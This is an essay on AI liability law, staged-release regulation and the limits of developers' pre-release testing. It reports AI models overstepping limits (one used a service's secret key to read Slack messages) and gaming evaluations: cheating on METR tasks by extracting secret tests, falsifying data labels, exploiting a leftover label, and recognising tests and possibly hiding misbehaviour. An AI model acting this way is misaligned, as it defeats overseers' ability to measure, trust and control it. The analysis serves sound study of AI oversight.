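Lawsuits can also reveal information that a company would rather keep private. In American litigation, a plaintiff can demand internal documents and question employees under oath, which few journalists or customers can do. According to Ramakrishnan, Assaf Jacob and Roy Shapira argue in *An Information-Production Theory of Liability Rules* (2022) that negligence is better than strict liability at revealing dangerous corporate behaviour, because a plaintiff who must prove fault has to investigate how the company managed its risks. The publicity then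 hurts the company's reputation, and other people can use the facts.

The best evidence Ramakrishnan cites for this is Conor Dwyer Reynolds's 2016 study of car recalls in the United States. Reynolds reported empirical evidence that litigators' own investigations help start recalls. He argued that the legal test for a defective design matters, because a plaintiff who has to show that a car's risks outweighed its benefits will usually hire an engineer to examine it. The study covers the discovery of defects in cars already on the road, so it can't show whether fear of lawsuits led manufacturers to run more or fewer tests.

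Defects are also easier to investigate and correct in cars than in AI models. An engineer can take apart the car that crashed, and the federal road safety agency can order a recall once it knows about the defect. If an AI provider has already replaced the model, the plaintiff depends on what the company kept. Litigation can force the company to produce results only from tests it ran.

Ramakrishnan also quotes a claim that the reputational damage from litigation deters companies more than the money they lose. The studies behind this claim concern corporate crime and fraud, which give a company's partners reason to stop trusting it. An unforeseen chatbot failure may not hurt a developer's reputation as much, although evidence that the developer had ignored a warning probably would.

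Ramakrishnan nevertheless wants to make some cases easier to bring. Under his proposed "malfunction doctrine", a plaintiff could reach a jury by showing that a model had behaved in a clearly flawed way, without further proof of carelessness. Jacob and Shapira's theory implies that lawsuits would then produce less information. Ramakrishnan answers that it is arguably wrong to make an injured person pay for an investigation that benefits everybody else. He adds that plaintiffs will investigate anyway in the hope of larger damages, as those suing over chatbot deaths have begun to do. That seems likely when the damages are large, but a customer with a modest claim would probably take the easier route and settle.

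### When nobody could have predicted the harm

Gabriel Weil, another law professor, defends strict liability for cases where tests can't help. In *Abnormally Dangerous Algorithms*, a manuscript of July 2026, he argues that under negligence law a company is liable only if it left out a reasonable precaution. If a model does harm through behaviour that "current science cannot predict or prevent", a court cannot name a precaution the developer should have taken, so the developer pays nothing. Strict liability would make the developer weigh that risk when deciding whether to release the model at all. Economists make the same point about driving. No court would find a truck driver careless for choosing a longer, prettier route, but if he had to pay for every accident, he would drive the extra miles only if they were worth the extra danger.

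Ramakrishnan replies that releasing a model despite a serious remaining risk can itself be careless. He cites a 2014 decision in which a Pennsylvania court held that a drug company breaches its duty if it sells a drug it knows, or should know, is too harmful for anyone to take. He found no case in which an AI developer had argued in its defence that its model's dangerous behaviour was impossible to predict. Developers instead said they had taken reasonable precautions. He thinks juries would react badly to the claim that the behaviour was unpredictable and might award punitive damages.

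He is right that negligence law can apply to the decision to release. But the Pennsylvania rule depends on what the company knew or should have known, and a drug company has trial results to learn from, while a developer may know only that it cannot rule out a dangerous failure. A jury might treat that uncertainty as a reason to hold the model back, which would give developers a strong reason to reduce it by investigating. Or it might see an unavoidable accident, and then Weil's objection would stand. As far as Ramakrishnan could find, no developer has tried that defence, so courts haven't had to choose.

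Weil also points out that proving a developer should have run more tests is not enough to win a lawsuit. The pharmacy's customer would also have to show that a test in her language would have found the dosing error and that the developer would then have fixed it or withheld the model. If plaintiffs can't show this, developers lose little by not testing. Ramakrishnan answers that courts often relax the requirement when the carelessness is clear. In a 1998 case, Judge Guido Calabresi ruled that if an act is negligent because it makes a certain kind of accident more likely, and that kind of accident then happens, a jury may conclude that the act caused it. Ramakrishnan concedes that this version of the rule may be especially generous to plaintiffs. Where courts follow it, failing to test exposes the developer to liability.

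For the largest harms, Ramakrishnan argues that negligence gives better incentives than strict liability because a developer that takes enough care can escape bankruptcy, whereas under strict liability it loses everything however careful it was. His example supports this less well than he suggests. A developer with $5 billion in assets could cause $200 billion of damage. It can spend $10 million to cut the risk to 1%, $50 million to cut it to 0.5%, or $200 million to cut it to 0.1%. He says negligence gives it a significant incentive to choose either of the two more expensive options. But with the cheapest option it expects to lose at most $60 million, including the $10 million, because it can't lose more than its assets. It would therefore gain by spending $50 million if that guaranteed a finding that it had been careful, but it would not spend $200 million, even though that is by far the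 best option for society. It also wouldn't pay much to learn which precautions work if the answer might be the expensive ones.

### Who could explain the model to a jury

Even a plaintiff who obtains every relevant document may need an expert to explain them to a jury. Ramakrishnan expects such experts to be hard to find, because few people outside the industry understand frontier models and many of those who do have ties to it. Several of METR's staff, for example, used to work at companies such as OpenAI and Google DeepMind. He supposes that many experts like them still own shares or options in their former employers, but gives no figures. Organisations that test models also depend on developers for access, which a developer could withdraw after hostile testimony.

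Academics are less exposed to this problem, but they still face it. Ramakrishnan quotes Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, who thinks that industry has captured academic computer science. Narayanan says that even if researchers refuse a company's money, their work succeeds only if it is accepted by a community whose agenda the companies set.

An expert with industry ties would not necessarily mislead a court, and a former employee may be the only person able to recognise that a test was inadequate. But a defendant's lawyers could use those ties to attack the expert's credibility, which may make good witnesses reluctant to appear. A regulator would recruit technical staff from much the same people, but it could require them to sell their shares and could give them access to models that did not depend on a developer's goodwill.

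The malfunction doctrine partly addresses this shortage, since a plaintiff would not need an expert to show that the developer had been careless. It would help the pharmacy's customer if she had kept a copy of the conversation and the dose was plainly wrong. It would help much less for a hospital that lost its records in a cyberattack, because the hospital would still need an expert to prove that the attacker used a particular model and could not have managed without it.

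## Rules for a regulator that cannot see what developers believe

Unlike a jury, which hears from experts after the harm has happened, a regulator deciding whether to allow a release has to act beforehand, when well-informed people may still disagree about whether the model is dangerous at all. Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026) ask in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* which rules work in that situation, and point out that even the pioneers of the field are divided. Geoffrey Hinton left Google to speak openly about the dangers of AI, while Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist until 2025, has dismissed such fears as overblown.

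In Shavell's model, firms are right about their own part of the risk. Here nobody knows the true risk, and developers are at least as optimistic as the regulator and usually more so. The regulator cannot observe how optimistic any particular developer is.

### Why an optimist ignores the bill

The numbers in this example are invented. A developer can earn 100 by releasing a model to everyone, but a full release does 1,000 of harm if the model is dangerous. The developer could first release it to 5% of users, which would cost 20 in delay and would always reveal any danger. A dangerous model would do 50 of harm during the test, and the developer would then withdraw it. The developer puts the chance of danger at 2% and the regulator puts it at 20%. The table shows what each expects if the developer must pay for all the harm.

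| | Developer's estimate (2%) | Regulator's estimate (20%) |
|---|---|---|
| Release at once | 100 − 20 = 80 | 100 − 200 = −100 |
| Test first | 98 − 20 − 1 = 77 | 80 − 20 − 10 = 50 |

The developer releases at once despite being fully liable, because it thinks it will probably never have to pay. Testing would cost 3 if the developer is right, while skipping the test would cost 150 if the regulator is right. Anyone who thinks there is more than about a 2% chance that the regulator's estimate is correct should therefore want the test.

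Guerreiro and colleagues treat full liability as a tax on realised harm. They prove that it leads to the best decisions about testing and release if the developer and society hold the same beliefs, but fails if the developer is more optimistic. The regulator could compensate by raising the damages, but it would have to know by how much. In the example, the developer would test if damages were about 1,160. A developer that put the risk at 0.2% would test only if damages exceeded 10,600. At that level, a developer that shared the regulator's estimate would abandon the model, though testing it would be worth 50 to society.

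The regulator could instead charge in advance for the harm it expects, which would be 200 for a full release and 10 for the test. This would work in the example. The developer would expect to lose 100 by releasing at once and to gain 68 by testing. But it works only because the example fixes the size of the test, whereas developers in the economists' model choose how many users to include. The chance of learning the truth from n users is

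(n/κ)^α,

where κ is the number of users that makes learning certain and α is between 0 and 1, so each extra user adds less than the one before. An optimist expects the test to end in a profitable release, so it values the information too highly and includes too many people. If α is one half, their formula implies that the developer in the example would test on 50% more users than the regulator wants.

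A tax that corrected for this would have to depend on the developer's beliefs. If the regulator asked, the developer would pretend to be gloomier than it is, because pessimists would pay less. A single tax rate for all developers can only suit them on average. (Guerreiro and colleagues note that a tax could still work if it confiscated a developer's revenue whenever it departed from the best choice, but that is a ban in all but name.)

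### Test first, then decide

Their solution has two stages. If the regulator expects a model's benefits to exceed its harm, it allows full release without a test. Otherwise it tests the model by limiting release to a set number of users. After the test, it compares benefits and harm again and either allows full release or orders the developer to withdraw the model. They assume every developer is at least as optimistic as the regulator, so each wants to include at least as many users as the limit allows and releases to exactly that number. The regulator therefore gets the test it wants without knowing what any developer believes.

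This outcome is best only if welfare is measured using the regulator's own estimate of the risk, as the economists choose to do. That is a big assumption, because the developer's 2% estimate might rest on months of tests that the regulator has never seen, in which case the rule overrides the better judgement. In the example, the loss from that mistake is only 3, compared with 80 from wrongly banning the model. The regulator also doesn't need a precise estimate, since it should order the test if it puts the risk anywhere between about 2.4% and 53%. That is probably a better argument for the rule than the proof that it is optimal.

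The rule does not help if the developer is more worried than the regulator, perhaps because of a bad result it has kept to itself. The regulator might then allow a release that the developer knows to be dangerous. Liability would work better in that case, and Guerreiro and colleagues accept that it does well when developers know much more than regulators and the two don't disagree much. But a developer that agreed with the regulator's 20% and could pay no more than 100 in damages would expect 80 from releasing at once and 50 from testing, so it would release at once, as the optimist would.

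The first version of *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2023) concluded that neither regulatory approval nor compulsory testing was enough. Compulsory testing combined with liability came close to the best outcome if tests were cheap, even for developers with limited liability. The economists have since changed their minds, which suggests that the result depends heavily on the assumptions of the economic model. For AI, the earlier combination looks safer, because tests protect against developers who are too optimistic about the risks, and liability gives developers who privately know of a problem some reason to hold back a release.

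### What a small test has to show

Financial regulators already use staged release. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority introduced "regulatory sandboxes" in 2015, which let firms test products on a limited number of customers, and more than 50 regulators have since followed. As an example from AI, Guerreiro and colleagues cite Anthropic's Project Glasswing, a restricted release of its Claude Mythos model announced in April 2026. They say that when they first presented their paper, people often found it implausible that a firm would deliberately hold back a product to learn about its risks to society. Glasswing shows that a developer can do this, but Anthropic chose to, so the case is weak evidence of how a regulator would fare with a reluctant developer.

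The rule works only if harm grows with the number of users, as Guerreiro and colleagues assume. That is reasonable for a pharmacy assistant that gives bad dosing advice, since a test on 5% of customers would cause roughly 5% of the harm. But if a model could help somebody write a computer worm, one user may be enough to cause all the harm. If the full 1,000 of harm could happen during the test, the expected value of testing would be −140, worse than releasing the model immediately. The regulator should then refuse the release, or have people it trusts test the model in a closed setting.

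The test must also catch most dangerous models. If it catches a share s of them and the rest go on to full release, the regulator's expected value from ordering the test is 170s − 120. Refusing the release is worth zero, so the test is worth ordering only if it catches more than about 71% of dangerous models.

A small trial could easily fall short of that. If one conversation in a million leads to serious harm, a trial of 100,000 conversations has less than a 10% chance of including one that does. The choice of users matters too. Trusted business customers are unlikely to attempt the crimes that a regulator worries about, and a trial of the pharmacy's assistant might include nobody who writes in the language it handles badly. Some models also behave differently when they are being tested.

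Developers could take advantage of these weaknesses. In the economists' model, everyone sees the test result, but in practice the developer may choose the users and hold the logs, and it earns nothing from an AI model that fails. A regulator would therefore need to choose the participants, define failure and see the raw records.

Finally, the regulator has to be able to undo the release, which it can't do once a developer has published a model's files. Guerreiro and colleagues find that the regulator should allow or forbid irreversible releases based on its estimate of the risk. A developer could run a trial on its own servers before publishing the files, but the trial would show little about how the model behaves without its safeguards.

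### When courts blame the wrong firm

The two-stage rule produces information that nobody had before. Schwartzstein and Shleifer want regulators to gather information because courts make mistakes. In their model, each firm already knows whether its product is safe, and extra precautions help only if the product is unsafe. After an accident, a court can tell whether the firm took the precautions but sometimes misjudges whether the product needed them.

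Suppose precautions cost $10 million, an unsafe firm that skips them has a 10% chance of an accident, and courts correctly identify unsafe firms 80% of the time. Damages must be at least $125 million to make unsafe firms take precautions. If safe firms have an 8% chance of an accident and courts wrongly condemn them 30% of the time, then at that level of damages each safe firm expects to pay $3 million, even though it was right to skip the precautions. A safe project that would earn its owner only $2 million won't start, however much it would benefit everyone else.

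A regulator can prevent this by classifying products in advance and telling courts to go easy on those it judged safe. The regulator also makes mistakes, so the system helps only if the regulator sorts firms well enough. Schwartzstein and Shleifer would give firms judged safe complete immunity from lawsuits if even an unsafe product without precautions would do more good than harm. Otherwise, those firms should still pay reduced damages. They think immunity might suit vaccines but not aircraft maintenance. By the same test, immunity might be reasonable for the maker of a useful medical assistant, but not for the developer of a model that could help someone build a biological weapon.

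Their argument also depends on projects benefiting society more than they benefit their owners. If owners captured all the benefit, strict liability would lead to the right decisions without a regulator, however often courts misjudged which firms were safe. Many uses of AI may well benefit people other than the owners. The argument also assumes that every firm knows whether its project is safe, which is less likely to be true of a developer and its newest model.

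The loss they describe may already be happening. The Harvard economist Fryer writes in *The Economics of Regulating AI*, a 2026 newspaper article, that companies he works with have abandoned hiring algorithms that chose more on merit than human judgement alone did, because the legal risk wasn't worth it. This evidence is anecdotal, and he blames the breadth of the laws as well as the penalties.

### Letting firms choose their own terms

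Fryer thinks that regulators' basic difficulty is that they can't see a company's true costs, motives or daily behaviour. He proposes offering companies a choice of rules and learning from what they choose. For example, a company could open its systems to an auditor in return for light duties, or refuse the auditor and face strict liability for any harm. A company with something to hide would presumably refuse the auditor.

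This would be hard to arrange. A company that was certain its model was safe would expect to pay nothing under strict liability, so it would have no reason to pay for an auditor unless the liability option had a fixed cost, such as compulsory insurance. A company that couldn't pay for a disaster would also have little to fear from liability. And the choice would show the regulator only what a company believes. An optimistic company with a dangerous model would choose the same terms as a company whose model really was safe, and the regulator would learn of the danger only if an auditor found it.

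*Incentive Aware AI Regulations* (Singh, Rodemann and colleagues, 2026) proposes that a provider pay an entry fee and choose a licence that caps its earnings according to how its model performs on tests. The regulator designs the licences so that a provider that breaks the rules can't expect to recover the fee, while one that complies can choose a profitable licence. In one experiment, the fee was 15 and the maximum earnings were 250. If a licence paid either 250 or nothing, the regulator would have to ensure that a non-compliant provider won the 250 at most 6% of the time.

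That experiment used software that tells waterbirds from landbirds in photographs. The regulator wanted to exclude models that relied on the background instead of the bird. A model trained to avoid that mistake reached the maximum of 250, and an ordinary model couldn't earn back its fee.

Singh and colleagues prove that a regulator can keep out every non-compliant provider and admit every compliant one only if any random mixture of failing models also fails. Many sensible rules don't have this property. Suppose a pharmacy assistant must answer correctly at least 80% of the time in both Polish and Turkish. One model scores 95% in Polish and 70% in Turkish, and another scores the reverse, so both fail. If the provider sends each question to one of them at random, the mixture scores 82.5% in both languages and passes.

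Singh and colleagues regard this as evasion, because neither model has improved. That is debatable here, because Turkish speakers would get better answers than from the first model alone. But the regulator can't easily stop providers from mixing models. If it refuses every such mixture, it must also refuse an honest provider whose single model scores 82.5% in both languages, because the results look the same. If it judges the average score instead, with equal numbers of questions in each language, the first model passes despite getting 30% of the Turkish questions wrong. The same problem affects most checklists, since a provider can mix models that fail different items.

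The method allows a regulator to keep sampling a model's answers after release and to adjust the licence, which would make it harder for a provider to pass with one model and sell another. The regulator would also have to control what a provider earns, or fine it based on the same evidence. The method assumes that providers know how their models will perform. A provider that wrongly believes its model complies will pay the fee and enter the market. It will probably lose money, but customers will have used the model by then.

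## What developers' own tests reveal and miss

A provider can choose the right licence only if it can predict how its model will behave, and it bases that prediction mostly on tests before release. In 2026 the leading developers published long accounts of their tests. These include many findings that nobody else could have made, but the developers also admit that the tests leave some of the most important questions open.

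### What only the developer can see

Developers can test more revealing versions of a model than the public ever gets to use. Before release, they train the model to refuse dangerous requests and usually add classifiers that block what gets past the refusals. A customer who asks the released model for help with an attack learns little about what it could do. To find out, the developer can switch off the classifiers or build a "helpful-only" version with little or no training to refuse.

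OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) shows that testing only the public version of a model can be misleading. OpenAI measured how often its models completed requests for proof-of-concept exploits, which are working demonstrations that an attacker could use a software flaw. With ordinary safeguards, Astra completed 2.4% of the requests and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, completed 5%, so someone who tested only the public versions would have concluded that Astra was weaker. But with the looser safeguards that OpenAI offers for authorised defensive work, Astra completed 92% and Sol 90%. In a private test on 22 pieces of software similar to some that OpenAI uses, Astra broke ten and Sol broke one.

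OpenAI can also test models on its own staff's work. It had Astra and Sol each redo the final step of 54,218 tasks that employees had given to Codex, its coding agent, while another model simulated the tools. A monitoring system flagged 34 of Astra's runs and 73 of Sol's for behaviour that a reasonable user would strongly object to. In one case, when a user asked why notifications were arriving twice, Astra took a secret key from a running service and used it to read messages on Slack, a workplace chat program. Astra behaved better than Sol overall, but it searched for passwords and keys more often. Because OpenAI has the training records, it could also report that mentions of how Astra would be graded or monitored became slightly more common in the model's written reasoning as training went on.

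Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, dated 22 September, reports that a helpful-only version planned and ran a simulated covert influence campaign better than Claude Opus 5 did, though not quite as well as Claude Mythos 5.1. It also reports that Anthropic's internal measures did not show that AI had caused a sustained doubling in the pace of the company's own development. An outsider could not check this without knowing how Anthropic's researchers spend their time.

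However, having the data does not always settle the question. In November, METR published an estimate that AI was making AI research inside Anthropic about 1.9 times faster, and possibly up to three times. A few days later, Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.2 and judged that its internal use of the model did not cross the relevant threshold. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz argues that Anthropic could not say this with confidence. METR's figure referred to a different, unreleased model, though he considers the two reasonably close in capability. Because the estimate of 1.9 is so close to the yardstick of about 2, the answer probably depends more on how one measures research speed than on who holds the records.

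### Why a test sets a floor

A model that breaks into a system during a test has shown that it can, but if it fails, it may be incapable or the testers may have given it a poor prompt, the wrong tools or too little time. Researchers use the term capability elicitation for getting a model's best performance out of it. OpenAI describes its own results as a "lower bound", because better prompts, further training, longer runs or different supporting software might produce behaviour that neither it nor its partners found in testing.

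More computing power raises the floor in an easily calculated way. Suppose that a model succeeds at some attack in 5% of attempts and that each attempt is independent of the others. A test that allows one attempt will usually record a failure. An attacker who can afford 64 attempts, and can tell when one has worked, will succeed with probability

1 − 0.95^64 ≈ 96%.

A model's refusals can hide its capabilities as much as a lack of effort can. OpenAI gave Astra 60 multiple-choice questions about practical knowledge that someone would need to create a biological threat. Astra scored 63%, below OpenAI's warning level of 80%, which is based on experts' scores. It answered 38 questions correctly, refused 16 and got 6 wrong, so counting refusals as correct raises its score to 90%. That is the worst case, since Astra might have got some of those 16 wrong, but 10 right answers among them would have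 been enough to reach the warning level.

OpenAI did not find hidden ability in every test. On predicting how small changes affect a protein, the normal version of Astra scored 0.40 and a helpful-only version scored 0.35, so refusals evidently weren't holding the normal version back. Both scores were below the warning level of 0.60, but that level is less certain. OpenAI chose it after internal discussion and a survey of 14 outside experts, and acknowledges that setting one for this task is difficult.

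Cyberattack tests give the clearest sign that effort matters. OpenAI's experts asked Astra to find and exploit unknown flaws in a widely used browser, giving it web access, the source code and up to 64 subordinate agents. The experts could supervise for safety but not suggest ideas. Astra had a working attack after 29 hours, but the experts found that the version it attacked lacked some of the usual protections. Astra adapted the attack to the official release in another 12 hours. It also broke the core of a well-protected operating system within 12 hours.

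Irregular, a security company that tested Astra for OpenAI, found that it solved 86 of 226 challenges, compared with 34 for Sol. But Astra solved none of the seven hardest challenges, and Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. The two exercises used different targets, so comparing them does not measure elicitation precisely. That would require running the same model on the same targets with different amounts of time, help and computing power. Still, the difference mattered because OpenAI's highest level of cyber risk concerns attacks on hardened systems. With only Irregular's results, OpenAI might well have put Astra in a lower category.

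Tests can also make a model look more capable than it is. Astra got a perfect score on ExploitBench, which asks models to turn known flaws in a browser component into attacks. OpenAI suspects that the score is inflated, because Astra may have seen the flaws in training. In one case it failed to exploit the assigned flaw, recalled a different one and used that. OpenAI then built a new version from flaws that became public only after Astra's training data ended, and Astra still did far better than Sol. In a biology test, some early versions of Astra used a label that the testers had left in the software to work out how many correct answers to expect.

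Developers also make simple mistakes in their own tests. On 22 September OpenAI corrected the scores it had published for Astra on several tests of medical conversations, because it had set up the tests wrongly. A pharmacy chain comparing models in the 19 days between the release and the correction would have been using the wrong scores.

### Three time horizons for one model

METR tries to express what a model can do as a length of time. It uses a set of software tasks, each with a recorded or estimated time that skilled people take to complete it. METR runs a model on all the tasks and fits a curve of its success rate against task length. Models succeed less often on longer tasks, and a model's 50% time horizon is the task length at which its curve falls to one half. A two-hour horizon means the model completes about half of the tasks that take a skilled person two hours. It does not measure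 how long the model itself runs.

In June, METR (2026) tried to measure GPT-5.6 Sol but could not get an estimate it trusted, because the model cheated too often. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test or using methods that the task forbids. For example, Sol hid code in a preliminary submission to find out the secret tests, and in another task it extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. METR detected cheating more often in Sol than in any public model it had tested with the same supporting software, so the estimate depended on how METR treated those attempts.

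| Treatment of cheating | Estimated 50% horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | Over 270 hours | None given |

According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it*, the lowest figure would put Sol roughly level with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, and the highest is nearly seven weeks of full-time work.

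Each method has a problem. Counting cheating as failure assumes that the model could not have done the task honestly, which nobody knows because it didn't try or gave up. Counting it as success credits the model with work it did not do. It also pushes the horizon far beyond the range in which METR considers its tasks reliable, so the estimate is an extrapolation. The cheating attempts were concentrated in some of the most informative long tasks, and excluding them left so little data that the upper end of the interval is more than five years of full-time work. In an earlier test of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR estimated a horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes, and the top of the range was less than five times the bottom. For Sol, the top of even the narrowest interval is eight times the bottom.

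This would be a problem for a law that relied on such a number. If a regulator required extra safeguards for models with a horizon above 40 hours, Sol would be exempt under METR's usual method and covered under either of the others. METR adds that the wording of the tasks and prompts can change how often a model cheats, so a developer could alter the result without changing the model.

METR fell back on test scores that OpenAI shared and on the long-term trend in AI to conclude that Sol was probably not far ahead of other leading models at software and research. It saw no sign that Sol could fully automate AI research. This judgement seems sensible, but it relies partly on the developer's own results. METR also worked under a confidentiality agreement that gave OpenAI the legal right to block conclusions based on non-public information. METR reports that it did not change its conclusions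 after OpenAI's review, and warns readers not to treat its work as formal oversight.

### 153 beginners in a laboratory

A time horizon describes what a model does by itself. For biological weapons, developers mostly worry about what a person could do with a model's help, which is much harder to test. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues ran the largest randomised trial of this so far, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026). They gave 153 people with little or no laboratory experience eight weeks to learn the skills involved in making a virus from its genetic sequence, using a harmless stand-in. Everyone could use the internet, and a randomly chosen half could also use the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers switched off.

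In the group with AI, 4 of 77 people (5.2%) completed the core tasks, compared with 5 of 76 (6.6%) in the group without it. This difference of one person is too small to show whether AI helps. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio of the two success rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the result is consistent with AI cutting a beginner's chances by three quarters or multiplying them by more than two and a half.

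Hong and colleagues expected about 19% of people to succeed without AI and 40% with it, and their trial was large enough to detect that difference. Far fewer people succeeded. At the observed success rate, the trial had about a 36% chance of detecting a true doubling of the odds. A standard calculation suggests that a trial would need roughly 500 to 600 people to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 6.6% to 13.2%.

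Other results suggest some benefit. At 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked, more people in the AI group got through. The AI group also mastered cell culture, keeping human cells alive and growing, about six days sooner. The researchers combined all five tasks in one statistical model and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62. But they chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than the main result.

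The trial is even less informative about newer models. Participants used models from mid-2025 and had GPT-5 only for about the last two weeks. By November 2026 Anthropic had released Claude Mythos 5.2, several generations after the Claude models in the trial, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Releases Claude Fable 5.2, Mythos 5.2* (2026). Participants also had only four hours of training in using AI, and 40% of those with access never uploaded an image, though a photograph of a failing experiment might have been the best way to get help. Hong and colleagues accept that their result may not be a good estimate of the worst case.

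Models look much more capable on written tests. Astra scored 56% on a set of hard questions about problems in virology experiments, on which the best fifth of human experts score about 31% or more. Experts can spot a model's wrong answers, but the beginners in the trial often couldn't. Models frequently gave them incorrect DNA sequences and recommended the wrong materials, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. Hong and colleagues think that written tests may exaggerate how useful models are to beginners, and that the trial may show only how beginners used them after four hours of training.

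Anthropic studies a different group, experts who might design something new. Mowshowitz reports that teams of specialists worked with Claude Mythos 5.2 for up to 16 hours. In one scenario 13 of 16 people said they could not have done the task in that time without it, as did 14 of 16 in the other. Graders estimated that reproducing the teams' work without the model would take 15 working days, compared with 8.4 for Opus 5.5. No report scored higher than 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and Anthropic decided the model had not reached its threshold for helping to create novel weapons. Participants can easily misjudge how much a tool helped them, and in the trial by Hong and colleagues, users' confidence in the AI fell over time. Mowshowitz agrees with Anthropic's decision but complains that the company has not explained what result would have changed it.

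### When the model recognises the test

Tests of how a model behaves, as opposed to what it can do, have another weakness because the model may work out that it is being tested and behave differently. Developers can see some of this in the chain of thought, the text in which a model reasons before it answers.

Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, had three days with a nearly final version of Astra. In a simulated research task, Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs, while Sol had done so in 36 of 100. But across Apollo's tests, Astra's reasoning showed awareness of being tested in 41% of samples at one setting and 51% at a more intensive one, compared with 28% for an older model, GPT-5.5, at the first setting. Apollo concluded that Astra's low rate of misbehaviour was not substantial evidence either way.

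This would be easy to correct for if models always wrote down when they suspected a test. Suppose Astra had mentioned the test in half of the 10,000 runs and all 17 falsifications came from the other half. The falsification rate in that other half would be 0.34%, still about a hundredth of Sol's. But a model may recognise a test without mentioning it, and nobody can count those cases.

OpenAI met the same problem in its simulation of employees' tasks. Astra's reasoning showed awareness of a test in 9.6% of runs, compared with 2.8% for Sol and under 1% in the original work. On tasks where neither model had shown this awareness, Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags than Sol. The simulations were fairly realistic. When another model was asked to tell the real record from the simulated one, it picked the simulated one 43% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing. This is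 better evidence than most tests provide, but it only covers tasks like those OpenAI's employees set.

METR had raised a related worry in June, before anyone outside OpenAI had used Astra. It was somewhat reassured that OpenAI had discovered Sol's cheating and concealment, because a company that catches open misbehaviour would probably catch something worse. But it said it could become more concerned if later models misbehaved much less, because they might have learned to avoid detection. Astra misbehaves less than Sol in most of OpenAI's tests and shows more signs of recognising some of them. This could mean that Astra has learned to hide its faults, or that it is better behaved and good at recognising tests. METR thought testing before release could not settle the matter, and that outsiders would need deep access to the developer's internal systems.

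Anthropic has already had to revise one of its own risk assessments. In July, its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 still described the alignment risk from its most capable public model (the risk that the model would act against its developer's intentions) as very low. The *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 raised this to low on 1 September, after incidents during cybersecurity tests. Anthropic then added longer tasks, impossible tasks and scenarios based on real incidents to its tests. It acknowledges in *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) that the testing still has limits.

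### Deciding on "cannot rule out"

Developers have to make decisions before they can resolve such doubts. On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level of its Preparedness Framework, its scheme for deciding which safeguards a model needs. A model reaches that level if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets when given only a general goal. Although it had only a few days of preliminary results, OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements and began monitoring every use of the model as an agent. By 1 September it had finished its assessment, and Astra became its first model at the Critical level.

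Acting when a company "cannot rule out" a danger suits tests that show only the minimum a model can do. A company that waits for proof of danger will act too late if its testers haven't tried hard enough. Under "cannot rule out", weak testing leads to more caution, at least if the company is honest about how weak it was. Taken literally, though, the standard would always apply, because no test can rule out a capability completely. A company must have some probability in mind below which it stops worrying. OpenAI did not give one, so its announcement would have been true whether it put the chance at 5% or 60%.

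That vagueness matters less when deciding whether to investigate a model than when deciding whether to release it. In the earlier example of staged release, ordering a test made sense across a wide range of risk estimates, so "cannot rule out" is precise enough to justify one. Deciding whether a model that has reached the threshold should go to the public, and with which safeguards, requires a more precise estimate.

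Companies also apply precaution unevenly. OpenAI treats Astra as High risk in biology as a precaution because it exceeded the warning level in three of four tests, though the company accepts that laboratory studies might show otherwise. Anthropic was somewhat uncertain whether Mythos 5.1 could help create novel weapons, but decided that it had not reached that threshold. The evidence differed, and Anthropic may well have been right. But each developer chose what to assume when in doubt, and an outsider would find it hard to say how much doubt is enough to justify precaution.

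A published statement of this kind would be useful evidence in court. A developer that had announced it could not rule out a dangerous capability could hardly argue later that the harm was unforeseeable. That gives a cautious company a reason to keep such doubts to itself, as one would expect from Ramakrishnan's argument about damaging records. OpenAI published its doubt anyway, although it knew it would soon have to explain the restrictions on Astra to customers.

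### Which hazards developers know best

Developers' knowledge advantage is clearest for cyberattack risks. An expert can check within hours whether an exploit works, without harming anyone. Developers can also test the model without safeguards for as long as they like, while customers get a version that refuses such requests. Because developers can discover these risks themselves, liability can give them a reason to reduce them. A reporting duty would also be easy to write. It could require developers to share their results from tests without safeguards and state how much time and computing power they used, since a failed attack means little without those figures.

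The developer has much less of an advantage in judging how far AI would help a beginner to make a biological weapon. Its private test scores measure how well the model answers questions, and the trial by Hong and colleagues suggests that these scores are a poor guide to what happens in a laboratory. Finding out would take hundreds of people and many weeks, by which time the developer would have replaced the model. Any one company also has little reason to pay for such a trial, because the results would apply to its competitors' models too. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, was one of the two funders of the Hong trial, and governments or the industry as a whole will probably have to pay for any larger one.

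Nobody can yet say before release how a model behaves when it believes no one is checking. The developer has the training records and the chain of thought, so it can see warning signs that others can't, but it learns little from finding none. The threat of damages would not make the tests more informative. It could make a developer more reluctant to release a model it doesn't understand, unless the possible harm is so large that the company could never pay for it.

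## What drug regulators learn by seeing every company's trials

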